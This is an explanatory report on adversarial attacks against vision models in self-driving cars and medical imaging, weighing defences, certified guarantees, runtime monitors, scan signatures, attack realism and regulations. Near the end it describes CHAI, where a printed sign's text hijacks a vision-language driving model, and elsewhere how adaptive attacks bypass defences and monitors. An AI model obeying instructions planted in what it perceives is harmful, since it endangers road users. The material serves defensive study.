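The top-ranked model is an adversarially trained network whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the activations of a similar network. It would rank first under AutoAttack alone, but it falls to second when an attack that uses BPDA to bypass the added component is also counted. The neural ODE defence lost seven points when it was tested on images made by attacking the model it was built on.

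RobustBench accepts only defences that use no randomness, have usable gradients and don't run an optimisation for each input, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. This makes its scores more trustworthy than most, although a better attack could still lower them.

Robustness is harder to achieve on more varied images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top RobustBench model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a perturbation limit of only 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the top model on the leaderboard. The best achievable figure is probably higher, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training a large network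 on a much bigger dataset.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

The table understates how much clean accuracy is lost in making a CIFAR-10 model robust. The robust leader is only 1.1 points below the table's ordinary model, but that model is old. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with several ordinary baselines. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, so the robust leader makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean images. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Bunzel had to use a related design as the baseline for about half of the models, so individual comparisons are rough.

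The losses in accuracy on ordinary images can be larger for driving data. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to recognise German traffic signs and tested them on signs with adversarial shadows. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of YOLOv5-cls on shadowed signs from about 56% to 69%, but lowered it on ordinary signs from 95% to 74%. The accuracy of ViT-small rose from 23% to 60% on shadowed signs and fell from 96% to 68% on ordinary ones.

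A developer can work out how common attacks must be before such a trade pays off. If a share q of all signs is under attack, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

q > loss on clean inputs / (loss on clean inputs + gain on attacked inputs).

For YOLOv5-cls this is 21/(21 + 13), or 62% of all signs, and for ViT-small it is 43%. Cars are unlikely to meet attacked signs that often. Better adversarial training might reduce accuracy on unattacked signs by less, as the leaderboard suggests. The attacks used in training did not include shadows, which may explain the modest gain.

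In medicine, the loss can fall on the patients who most need the model. Suppose two chest X-rays are identical except that one shows a faint nodule, 12 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. Within a limit of 8/255, an attacker can darken the nodule by six levels in one image and brighten the same spot by six levels in the other. The two images are then identical, so any model must be wrong about one patient. The same applies to any nodule up to 16 levels brighter than its surroundings. Training a model to resist such changes pushes it to ignore differences of this size, so it may miss faint nodules in ordinary scans.

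Overall accuracy can barely change even when adversarial training makes a model miss more cancers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 screened patients have cancer, and the training lowers the model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, from 90% to 80% on unattacked scans. Without attacks, the model misses ten more cancers, but these misses lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the same training raises sensitivity on attacked scans from zero to 50%. It then prevents more missed cancers than it causes only if more than one in six cancer scans is attacked.

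Filters that clean up an image before the model sees it can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues tested several on the camera model of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. For vehicles within 20 metres, a strong attack caused an average error of 34 metres, and randomising the image first reduced this to 5 metres. But for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, randomisation increased the average error under harmless random noise from 0.14 metres to 24 metres. A car that always used this filter would therefore misjudge the distance to faraway vehicles even when it wasn't under attack. The attacks were standard ones, and Athalye and colleagues had already broken similar filters with BPDA and EOT.

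### What a proof adds to an attack

An attack can show that a model fails, but showing that no allowed change makes it fail requires a proof. Without its rounding step, the toy pedestrian detector from the section on adaptive attacks computes 2a − b + c − 2d − 0.6 from four pixel values, and the original image scores 0.29. If each pixel can change by at most 0.04, the score can fall by at most 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.24, so it stays above zero and no allowed change can prevent the detection. With a limit of 0.08, the score could fall by 0.48, so the proof fails.

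A similar calculation shows, layer by layer, how far each inner value of a deep network could move. These ranges usually grow too wide to prove anything unless the developer trains the network to keep them narrow. One model trained this way on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two numbers, so it is known with far more certainty than the leader's 73.71%. But the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and most users would prefer a better model without a proof.

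### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for much larger networks, and RobustBench's maintainers cite Cohen and colleagues' 2019 work on it as an example of a random defence with provable guarantees. The method runs the original model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the most common class has a probability of at least p under this noise, no change to the image smaller than

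R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed model's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the correct answer and the wrong ones. If p is 0.99, the image lies 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that only 1% of the time. Moving the image a distance r towards the boundary reduces this margin by r/σ standard deviations, so the correct answer keeps its majority until r reaches 2.33σ.

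With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. If a change of this size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, each value changes by at most 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is 0.76 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The table compares some other changes with this radius.

| Change to the image | L2 norm | Covered by the guarantee? |
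|---|---|---|
| One value from black to white | 1.0 | Yes |
| A new scanner makes every value 5 grey levels brighter | 7.6 | No |
| Every value changes by 8 grey levels, the common limit for attacks | 12.2 | No |
| Fog lightens every value by a tenth of the range | 38.8 | No |
| A patch of 50 × 50 pixels changes each value inside it by half the range | 43.3 | No |

The smoothed model may still give the right answer in fog or on the new scanner, but the guarantee provides no evidence either way. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same within the radius, not whether the answer is correct. If the model misses a tumour in the original scan, it will miss it in every scan within that radius.

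A larger σ increases the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. A σ of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, and noise at that level can easily hide a small lesion or a distant pedestrian. Cohen and colleagues reported that their ImageNet model was correct and certified against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of images.

The method is also slow because it has to estimate the probability p by sampling. By the 3/n rule, if 300 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. For a camera with 20 frames per second, the model would have to run 6,000 times a second. Because p is estimated, there is also a small chance that a certificate is wrong, which developers can reduce by taking more samples.

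### Guarantees against a patch

A patch covers a small area but can change the pixels there completely, so defences against it need another kind of guarantee. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks that are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely hides any patch of the stated size, wherever it is.

The model classifies the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that answer. If one mask gives a different answer from the majority, PatchCleanser adds a second mask in each position in turn and accepts the minority answer only if it never changes. Suppose the model would recognise a stop sign correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that hides the patch then gives the right answer with any second mask, so PatchCleanser accepts that answer. A wrong minority answer changes when the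 second mask hides the patch, so PatchCleanser rejects it. With 36 masks, a developer can certify an image by checking 666 single masks and pairs.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image. Most methods with guarantees lose much more clean accuracy. But the guarantee applies only to patches within the stated size and number. In an image cropped to a traffic sign, a sticker one fifth of the image's width and height covers 4% of it, twice the area tested.

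The method also assumes that the object is still recognisable with parts of it hidden. That is reasonable for a stop sign that fills the image, but a small lung nodule or a distant pedestrian may disappear completely behind a mask. The model's answer then changes even without an attack, and no certificate is possible. A detector also has to find an unknown number of objects instead of choosing one label for the whole image. The 62.1% figure therefore can't be applied to a pedestrian detector or a scan reader.

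### A second sensor and a runtime monitor

A car with a camera and a radar may survive an attack on one of them, but this redundancy protects best when the sensors fail for different reasons. If the camera misses an obstacle once in 1,000 cases and the radar once in 100, and the misses are independent, both miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if heavy rain blinds both sensors once in 10,000 cases, they miss it together at least ten times as often as if their misses were independent.

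The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide an obstacle but only one to cause false braking. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking reverses this. The blurred-camera tests by Sahu and colleagues showed that having another sensor isn't enough by itself.

Sahu and colleagues also built a monitor to detect attacks while the car drives. It compares the images from three cameras with overlapping views, and each set of images with the previous one, because an attack often makes them inconsistent. It labels the images as normal or as one of three known attacks. The monitor runs outside the driving system and needs no access to its internals, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing car. The car could then sound an alarm or stop safely when the monitor detects an attack.

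The monitor learned from examples of the three attacks it is supposed to catch. It has no label for a fourth, and good results on the three would be little evidence of how it handles one. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks on such detectors are possible but suggest that these attacks may be too slow or need too much knowledge to be practical. That is plausible for an attack that has to respond to each camera frame, but less so for a printed poster, which an attacker can spend weeks optimising. Dense fog could get past a consistency check without any attacker, since it looks much the same to all three cameras and changes little between frames.

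False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. At the simulator's 20 frames per second, the monitor makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cause 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay the response to a real attack.

### Protecting the scan instead of the model

Because a scan is a file, hospitals can control who changes it, an option that car makers lack. After breaking five medical defences, Levy and colleagues recommend securing the hospital's systems and using digital signatures, which the DICOM standard already supports.

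To create a signature, the scanner computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. It stores the signature with the scan. Before the diagnostic model or a radiologist uses the scan, software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so the check fails. The check catches an erased tumour as reliably as invisible noise, and the defender doesn't need to know how the attack works.

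A signature protects the file only after it is signed. The file can have a valid signature even if there was a sticker on the camera lens, the patient moved during the scan, or reconstruction added a false detail. An attacker who steals the key or takes over the scanner can sign an altered scan. The hospital's software must also reject unsigned files, and any legitimate processing, such as resizing, requires a new signature. These are ordinary security problems, and solving them does not reduce diagnostic accuracy.

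A closed network means fewer people can reach the file. But Levy and colleagues cite researchers who broke into imaging archives over the internet and others who planted a device inside a hospital's network, so a hospital can't rely on the network alone. A closed network also doesn't stop people who are allowed to handle scans, such as the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario.

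| Protection | Failures it can address | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | Attacks and faults that affect one sensor | Conditions that affect both, and bad planning |
| Runtime monitor | Known attacks and visible inconsistencies | New or adaptive attacks, and consistent natural changes |
| Clinician review | Wrong model outputs on scans that still look right | Convincing edits, and delays from a wrong triage score |
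| Closed network | Tampering by outsiders | Insiders and natural artefacts |
| DICOM signature | Any change to the file after signing | Natural artefacts, and anything that happened before signing |

Signatures and closed networks don't protect against the natural failures that adaptive stress testing is meant to find. A model that misreads scans from a new machine will do so even in a secure hospital, so the hospital still has to test the model on scans from that machine.

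### Are vision-language models naturally robust?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim that vision-language models are "inherently more robust" to attacks on driving perception, even without adversarial training. If so, developers could avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes with such training.

They fine-tuned six such models on three tasks: recognising traffic signs, choosing whether to steer left, right or straight ahead, and finding vehicles. They then compared these models with conventional networks under three published attacks. One casts shadows on signs, another puts a dirty-looking patch on the road, and the third paints a camouflage pattern on a vehicle. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost, with averages calculated from the published results for models trained on a single task.

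| Task | Conventional networks | Vision-language models, range | Vision-language models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 39 and 73 | 8.6 to 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Steering direction | 40 | 0.3 to 14.3 | 7.8 |
| Finding vehicles | 33 to 35 | 0.1 to 7.1 | 5.4 |

The difference is large on every task, although the paper's summary somewhat overstates it. The summary reports an average loss of less than 8%, but the 18 results behind this table show an average loss of 8.7 points. Training one model for all three tasks gives an average loss of 8.3 points. The best model, NVILA-8B, lost almost no accuracy on two of the tasks.

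But MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not describe any attack optimised against the vision-language models. The road patch was designed to fool lane-detection networks, and the camouflage to fool vehicle detectors such as YOLOv3. The conventional vehicle detector they tested, YOLOv5, belongs to the same family as YOLOv3, so it is unsurprising that the camouflage worked better on it than on a model with a very different design. The vision-language models faced only transfer attacks, and the results may mostly reflect how different those models are from the original targets. It is likewise unclear whether the commercial cars that resisted published stop-sign stickers would resist stickers optimised against them.

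An adaptive test would be straightforward to set up. The models tested include LLaVA and Qwen-VL, whose weights are public, so a tester can compute gradients through the whole model. The tester could optimise the shadow, patch or camouflage to make a wrong written answer more likely, using EOT to cover different distances and lighting. If that proved difficult, attacking only the part that turns the image into numbers for the language model might be enough, in the way Tramèr and colleagues matched inner representations.

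No later study appears to have run this test on the fine-tuned driving models, and evidence from related systems gives little reason to expect them to pass. *Auto-ART* cites a study that found systematic weaknesses under attack in agents based on vision-language models, including in how they link words to what is in an image. This suggests that such models are not inherently robust, but the agents were not trained for driving, so the result doesn't show how large the losses would be on a road.

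A vision-language model could still be useful as a check on the existing perception system. MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest running the two together, so that an attacker would have to fool two very different models with the same sign. NVILA needed 80 milliseconds per image, within the 100 milliseconds they give as a typical target for driving, but it ran on a server processor that draws more power than most cars can spare. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels more than 11 metres, and compressing it to use less memory made it even slower.

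## Does the worst case matter if attacks are rare?

Most defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so they are worth using only if attacks are common enough. Researchers have fooled many perception models, but no one has reported a confirmed malicious attack of this kind on a vehicle. Sceptics conclude that developers should work on common failures instead. Supporters of worst-case testing reply that even a rare attack can do great harm, and that the tests reveal weaknesses that matter even without an attacker.

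### A bag over the stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why an attacker would use an adversarial stop sign. Designing one takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's perception model. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which works in any light and on every car. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over. Similarly, a hospital insider who wants a false diagnosis on file may find it easier to change the written report than the scan.

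Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the limits they face and looked for a real product or service to illustrate each case.

| What the altered input has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None found |
| Keep the original's content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Look innocent | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
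| Deliver a message or a working program | Spam and malware |
| Nothing in particular | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In more than fifty papers on defences, the attacker nevertheless received a random natural input and could change it only slightly. This setup is closest to the first row. Medical fraud may fit that row better than anything on the list. A dermatologist who alters a photograph of a mole needs it to match the patient's earlier photographs and satisfy a reviewer, but avoiding suspicion allows more change than a limit of a few brightness levels per pixel.

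An attacker can also simply wait for an unaltered input that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and point out that many defences make it easier. For example, the traffic-sign network YOLOv5-cls misread 5% of ordinary signs before adversarial training and 26% afterwards.

Resistance to small changes does not carry over to larger ones either. Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits had withstood every attack within its stated limit on the size of changes. Accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit but altered only the background, which kept the digits legible. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, they typically needed only six tries to find an error.

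Carlini and colleagues accept that a model robust to small changes may not be robust to realistic attacks, but they argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. The argument is convincing for an attacker who can edit the image file, but less so for one who has only paper and ink and can't set individual pixels.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, disagreed with part of the sceptical one. He argued that the average error rate matters less in security than whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He thought developers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold is far below the 43% and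 62% calculated earlier for traffic signs, but attacks would still have to be frequent to reach it. The comparison used a ten-step attack, and a stronger one would probably raise the threshold.

### What attackers do instead

Fraudsters attack phishing detectors every day, so these systems provide better evidence about real attackers than cars do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company that recognises fake websites with deep learning. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that were decades old.

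The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it may miss successful gradient attacks. Such an attack might produce a confident wrong answer, and the page would then never reach the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might prefer the faster approach, but researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human work.

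Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common. This is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' advice to test against an attacker who knows everything about the system. The test shows how badly the model can fail, and the developer can still guard against the likelier attacker first.

Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, whereas a phishing page earns money when it works. Insurance fraud with altered medical scans would also pay, so a lack of motive is a weaker reason to doubt that attacks will happen in medical imaging.

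### The dispute over moving cars

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could fool a moving car. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away. One attack lowered the detection rate from 65% to 29% at the shorter distance, but only from 28% to 27% at the longer one. They concluded that an approaching car would classify most frames correctly. They wrote that adversarial examples might prove a mere curiosity if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

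Their data don't rule out attacks as firmly as the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an attack had little room to lower detection further. Still, a pattern designed against a different model lowered it from 30% to 7% at that distance, though the pattern was less effective close up. Most importantly, they had not optimised any of the patterns for several distances. According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Nicolas Papernot, an early researcher in the field, expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern that works at different angles.

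Within days, OpenAI published *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which Athalye (2017) showed that an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat stopped fooling the classifier after a zoom of 0.2%. He then optimised the picture over random sizes and rotations, and the new version fooled the classifier across the whole range. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) described the approach in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. According to Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, another team put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it, and the detector missed the sign in almost every frame.

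By December, three of the four original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had fooled detectors themselves, but they report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that this took large, obvious changes. Two of the three signs they printed fooled the detector only occasionally. The detector missed the third, which had the most extreme pattern, in a video from a passing car, although poor contrast with a tree may have helped.

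The sceptics were therefore wrong that changes in distance and angle protect a car, although they correctly argued that subtle patterns rarely survive such changes. Most published stickers later failed on commercial cars too. An attacker who has to use a conspicuous pattern has less reason to choose it over covering the sign with a bag.

### The incident record

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for their 2023 paper and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. One of its entries, *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), is a news story about research, not a report of an attack. Searches on 4 December 2026 for vehicle cases found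 no confirmed malicious attacks either. Those searches did not cover medical devices, so whether such devices have been attacked remains an open question.

Lists of "real-world" attacks need careful reading for the same reason. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, some of them on products in use. It isn't obvious who would want to repeat these attacks.

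Natural failures, by contrast, have led to official investigations and recalls. The NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, and in October 2024 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 driverless cars because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Planning errors may have contributed to some of these crashes, but none required a deliberately designed input.

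The comparison favours work on natural failures, but an empty record of attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the chance of a confirmed attack on a vehicle were 28% every year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in the nine years from 2017 to 2025. Fewer cars relied on perception models in the early years, so the chance may also be rising. Some attacks would leave no trace. Crash investigators might notice a strange sticker on a sign, but a radiologist has little reason to suspect that someone erased a tumour.

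Suppose a team can either halve the number of crashes from a natural failure that causes 100 a year, or remove a weakness that an attacker could use to cause 1,000. The first option prevents 50 crashes a year. The second prevents more on average only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 5%, and we can't tell from the record whether it is.

### How one weakness spreads

The example assumes that a single attack can cause 1,000 crashes, which is possible only because cars with the same software share the same weaknesses. The stickers that fooled one commercial car would probably fool others with the same software, but they failed on the other brands. Bortsova and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, where attacks usually transferred best between models with the same design and pre-training. The potential harm therefore depends on how widely hospitals or drivers use one model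 and on how the attack spreads. Someone has to put up each sticker by hand, while an attacker inside an imaging archive can alter thousands of files.

Attackers also choose where and when to strike, so a low average failure rate does not limit the harm they can cause. Suppose 500 self-driving cars pass a stop sign each day, and their model misses one sign in 100,000. A car will miss this sign about once every 200 days. If a sticker makes the model miss the sign on a tenth of approaches, 50 cars a day will miss it, although the average failure rate across all signs in the country will barely change.

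A bag over the sign would hide it from all 500 cars, but also from human drivers, so someone would probably remove the bag sooner. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may work for longer, though they found no case in which the attack had to be invisible.

False claims of robustness can do harm even if nobody attacks. The chest X-ray defence MGM later failed under an adaptive attack, but a hospital that trusted its original tests might decide that it didn't need digital signatures. In such a case, the adaptive test is worth running however few attackers there are, because it corrects a claim the buyer relies on.

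### Do natural and adversarial failures share causes?

Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to test the worst case: to stop attackers, to find out how badly a system could fail through bad luck, and to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. If natural and adversarial failures share causes, searching for attacks would also help prevent ordinary accidents.

The formula behind randomised smoothing links a model's error rate under random noise to the size of the smallest successful attack. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, a model that gets 1% of noisy copies of an input wrong has its nearest error 2.33σ from that input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If it gets only one copy in a million wrong, the distance is 4.75σ. Making errors from noise 10,000 times rarer therefore only about doubles the size of the smallest successful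 attack.

A model can be extremely reliable under noise and still be easy to attack. A tester could also use the size of the smallest successful attack to estimate a failure rate too low to measure by sampling. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on three image networks are roughly consistent with this. Gilmer and colleagues cite a related result for an artificial dataset, where an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one input in 100 million. Nobody had shown such a tight link for real images.

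The evidence linking adversarial robustness to robustness against rain, new scanners and reflective clothing is much weaker than the evidence for random noise. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes such as newly collected photographs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but made models worse in fog and at low contrast. In lidar tests by Delecki and colleagues, the attack also missed the prediction failures that simulated rain caused.

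Some weaknesses have both natural and malicious triggers. Repeated patterns in the surroundings can cause errors in models that estimate distance from camera images, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An attacker could use black-and-white stripes to make an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is. Railings and shutters also have stripes, so a developer who learned of this weakness from an attack would have good reason to test the car near them.

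To test directly whether resistance to attacks predicts natural errors, researchers could adaptively attack many pedestrian detectors with similar clean accuracy, then measure each detector's errors in real rain, fog and darkness. If the detectors that best resist attacks also make the fewest natural errors, attacks are a useful shortcut for finding natural weaknesses. If the two are unrelated, developers need to test for each separately. The same experiment would work for models that read medical scans, with new hospitals and scanners in place of bad weather.

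### Is it getting cheaper to attack?

Language models have made some attacks easier. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, an attack on systems that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. The attacker prints a command on a sign, and the system treats the text as an instruction. Another language model helps find effective wording, and an algorithm then adjusts the colours and layout. Both steps work without access to the target's software. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on the driving model DriveLM.

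Ismail (2026) reports in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that, in one test, the word "Proceed" failed in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green. The researchers used simulations and a miniature robot car, and Ismail doesn't think existing self-driving cars are necessarily at risk yet. He adds that a car that misses a covered stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake, but a written command might cause a language-based system to override such safeguards.

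Editing scans has also become easier, because image editors can now follow written instructions.

Earlier studies reported attack success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers suggest. The paper attributes this gap to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

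Making an attack cheaper or easier matters only if attackers would then prefer it to the alternatives. Hiding a stop sign with a bag takes almost no money or effort, so a cheaper sticker changes little. A sign that makes a car drive through a crosswalk, or an edited scan that matches the patient's earlier ones, has no equally simple substitute. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the same attack on comparable products every year and record the money, queries and hours of skilled work required for both the attack and its simplest alternative.

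### Does a finding change the design?

Some worst-case findings would not lead developers to change anything. If a car already slows down at junctions where it sees no sign, a new way to hide stop signs may give its developers nothing to fix. Common natural errors may also be more urgent than rare attacks. Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See* mentions a Tesla that mistook a highway junction sign for a 105 mph speed limit. A developer could add a check for implausible speed limits without knowing whether an attack or an ordinary recognition error had caused the mistake.

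Other findings suggest specific changes. Some cars store a sign after a single detection. Their manufacturers could require several detections, which would make false signs less effective but would also make the cars react slightly later to real ones. In medicine, Levy and colleagues recommended digital signatures because five defences had failed.

A manufacturer could measure how often this happens by splitting a test budget between adaptive attacks and searches for natural failures, recording which findings led to a change, and checking on new drives or scans whether each change reduced errors. If the attacks led to few changes, or to changes that helped only against the attack itself, the money would be better spent searching for natural failures, unless the manufacturer had evidence that attackers were interested in its product.

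## What do regulators and standards require?

None of the main laws and standards for cars or medical devices explicitly requires adaptive worst-case testing of perception models. Some require the manufacturer to look for dangerous conditions, and the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. But they leave the choice of test to the manufacturer, so a lot depends on who checks the result.

Manufacturers must obey laws and regulations. Standards, which industry experts agree on through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. Guidance describes how a regulator would like companies to comply, and the regulator may still change it while it is a draft.

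### Accidents and attackers

Cars and medical devices each have separate rules for safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attackers). Suppose a car fails to detect a stop sign and drives past it. If a faulty chip corrupted the camera image, the failure falls under the standard ISO 26262. If low sun washed out the sign, the failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough.

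If someone puts a sticker on a road sign to make a car misread it, ISO 21448 does not apply, because it excludes cybersecurity threats. The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers threats to a car's functions, which could include this attack. But its methods come from protecting computers and networks, and the sticker touches neither. A safety team and a security team could each assume the other is dealing with it.

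In the table, "method open" means that a text requires or recommends evidence without naming a method for producing it. An approval authority is a government agency that approves a type of vehicle before sale. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU government authorises to check products.

| Instrument | Legal force | Does it require a search for worst cases? | Must the search adapt to the product and its defences? | Who checks? |
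|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Only for faults | No | A reviewer independent of the developers |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Yes, for natural conditions; method open | No | The manufacturer, unless a law or customer requires more |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Evidence of robustness; method open | No | The manufacturer, unless a law or customer requires more |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Evidence for a safety case; method open | No | An independent assessor |
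| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Threat analysis, with attack tests recommended | Not stated | An independent assessor, if the manufacturer decides on an assessment |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Threat analysis and tests of defences; method open | Not stated | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, due in force January 2027 | Evidence for critical situations; method open | Not stated | Approval authority |
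| US federal vehicle rules | Binding | No | No | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating later |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Binding, main scheme planned for 2027 | Not in the Act | Not in the Act | Government |
| FDA guidance on AI lifecycles | Draft of January 2025 | Lists evasion attacks as a threat; method open | No | FDA |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Final, not binding | No | No, the plan sets the tests in advance | FDA checks the plan, the manufacturer runs the tests |
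| US device cybersecurity law and guidance | Law binding, guidance not | Guidance recommends penetration tests | Partly | FDA |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Validation and information security; method open | No | Notified body, for most diagnostic software |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Binding from August 2028 | Measures against adversarial examples where appropriate; method open | Not stated | Notified body |
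| EU AI Act, vehicles | Indirect | Depends on future vehicle rules | Depends on future vehicle rules | Approval authority |

### Failures with and without a fault

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. For the most serious grade, the standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers test the car's response by introducing faults, such as a corrupted signal.

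Suppose a pedestrian detector running on perfect hardware has one dangerous miss every 1,000 hours. That is 100,000 times the rate the hardware target allows, but the target covers only hardware failures. A badly trained network has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct, although one could still call it a design fault.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written to address this gap. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, IIHS researchers made an unknown hazardous situation known when they found that two cars did not brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

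Adaptive stress testing suits this search well, but ISO 21448 also accepts other methods, including long test drives and randomly chosen inputs. In the heavy-rain tests by Delecki and colleagues, guided search found failures in about twice as many scenes as random search. A manufacturer could follow the standard with either method, but would find fewer problems to fix with random search.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers a model's whole life, from choosing training data to monitoring the car in use, and treats robustness as one of the properties that a safety argument may need. It does not prescribe a particular attack or search. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish quickly before experts have agreed on a full standard. ISO must review the specification within three years and can keep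 it for at most six.

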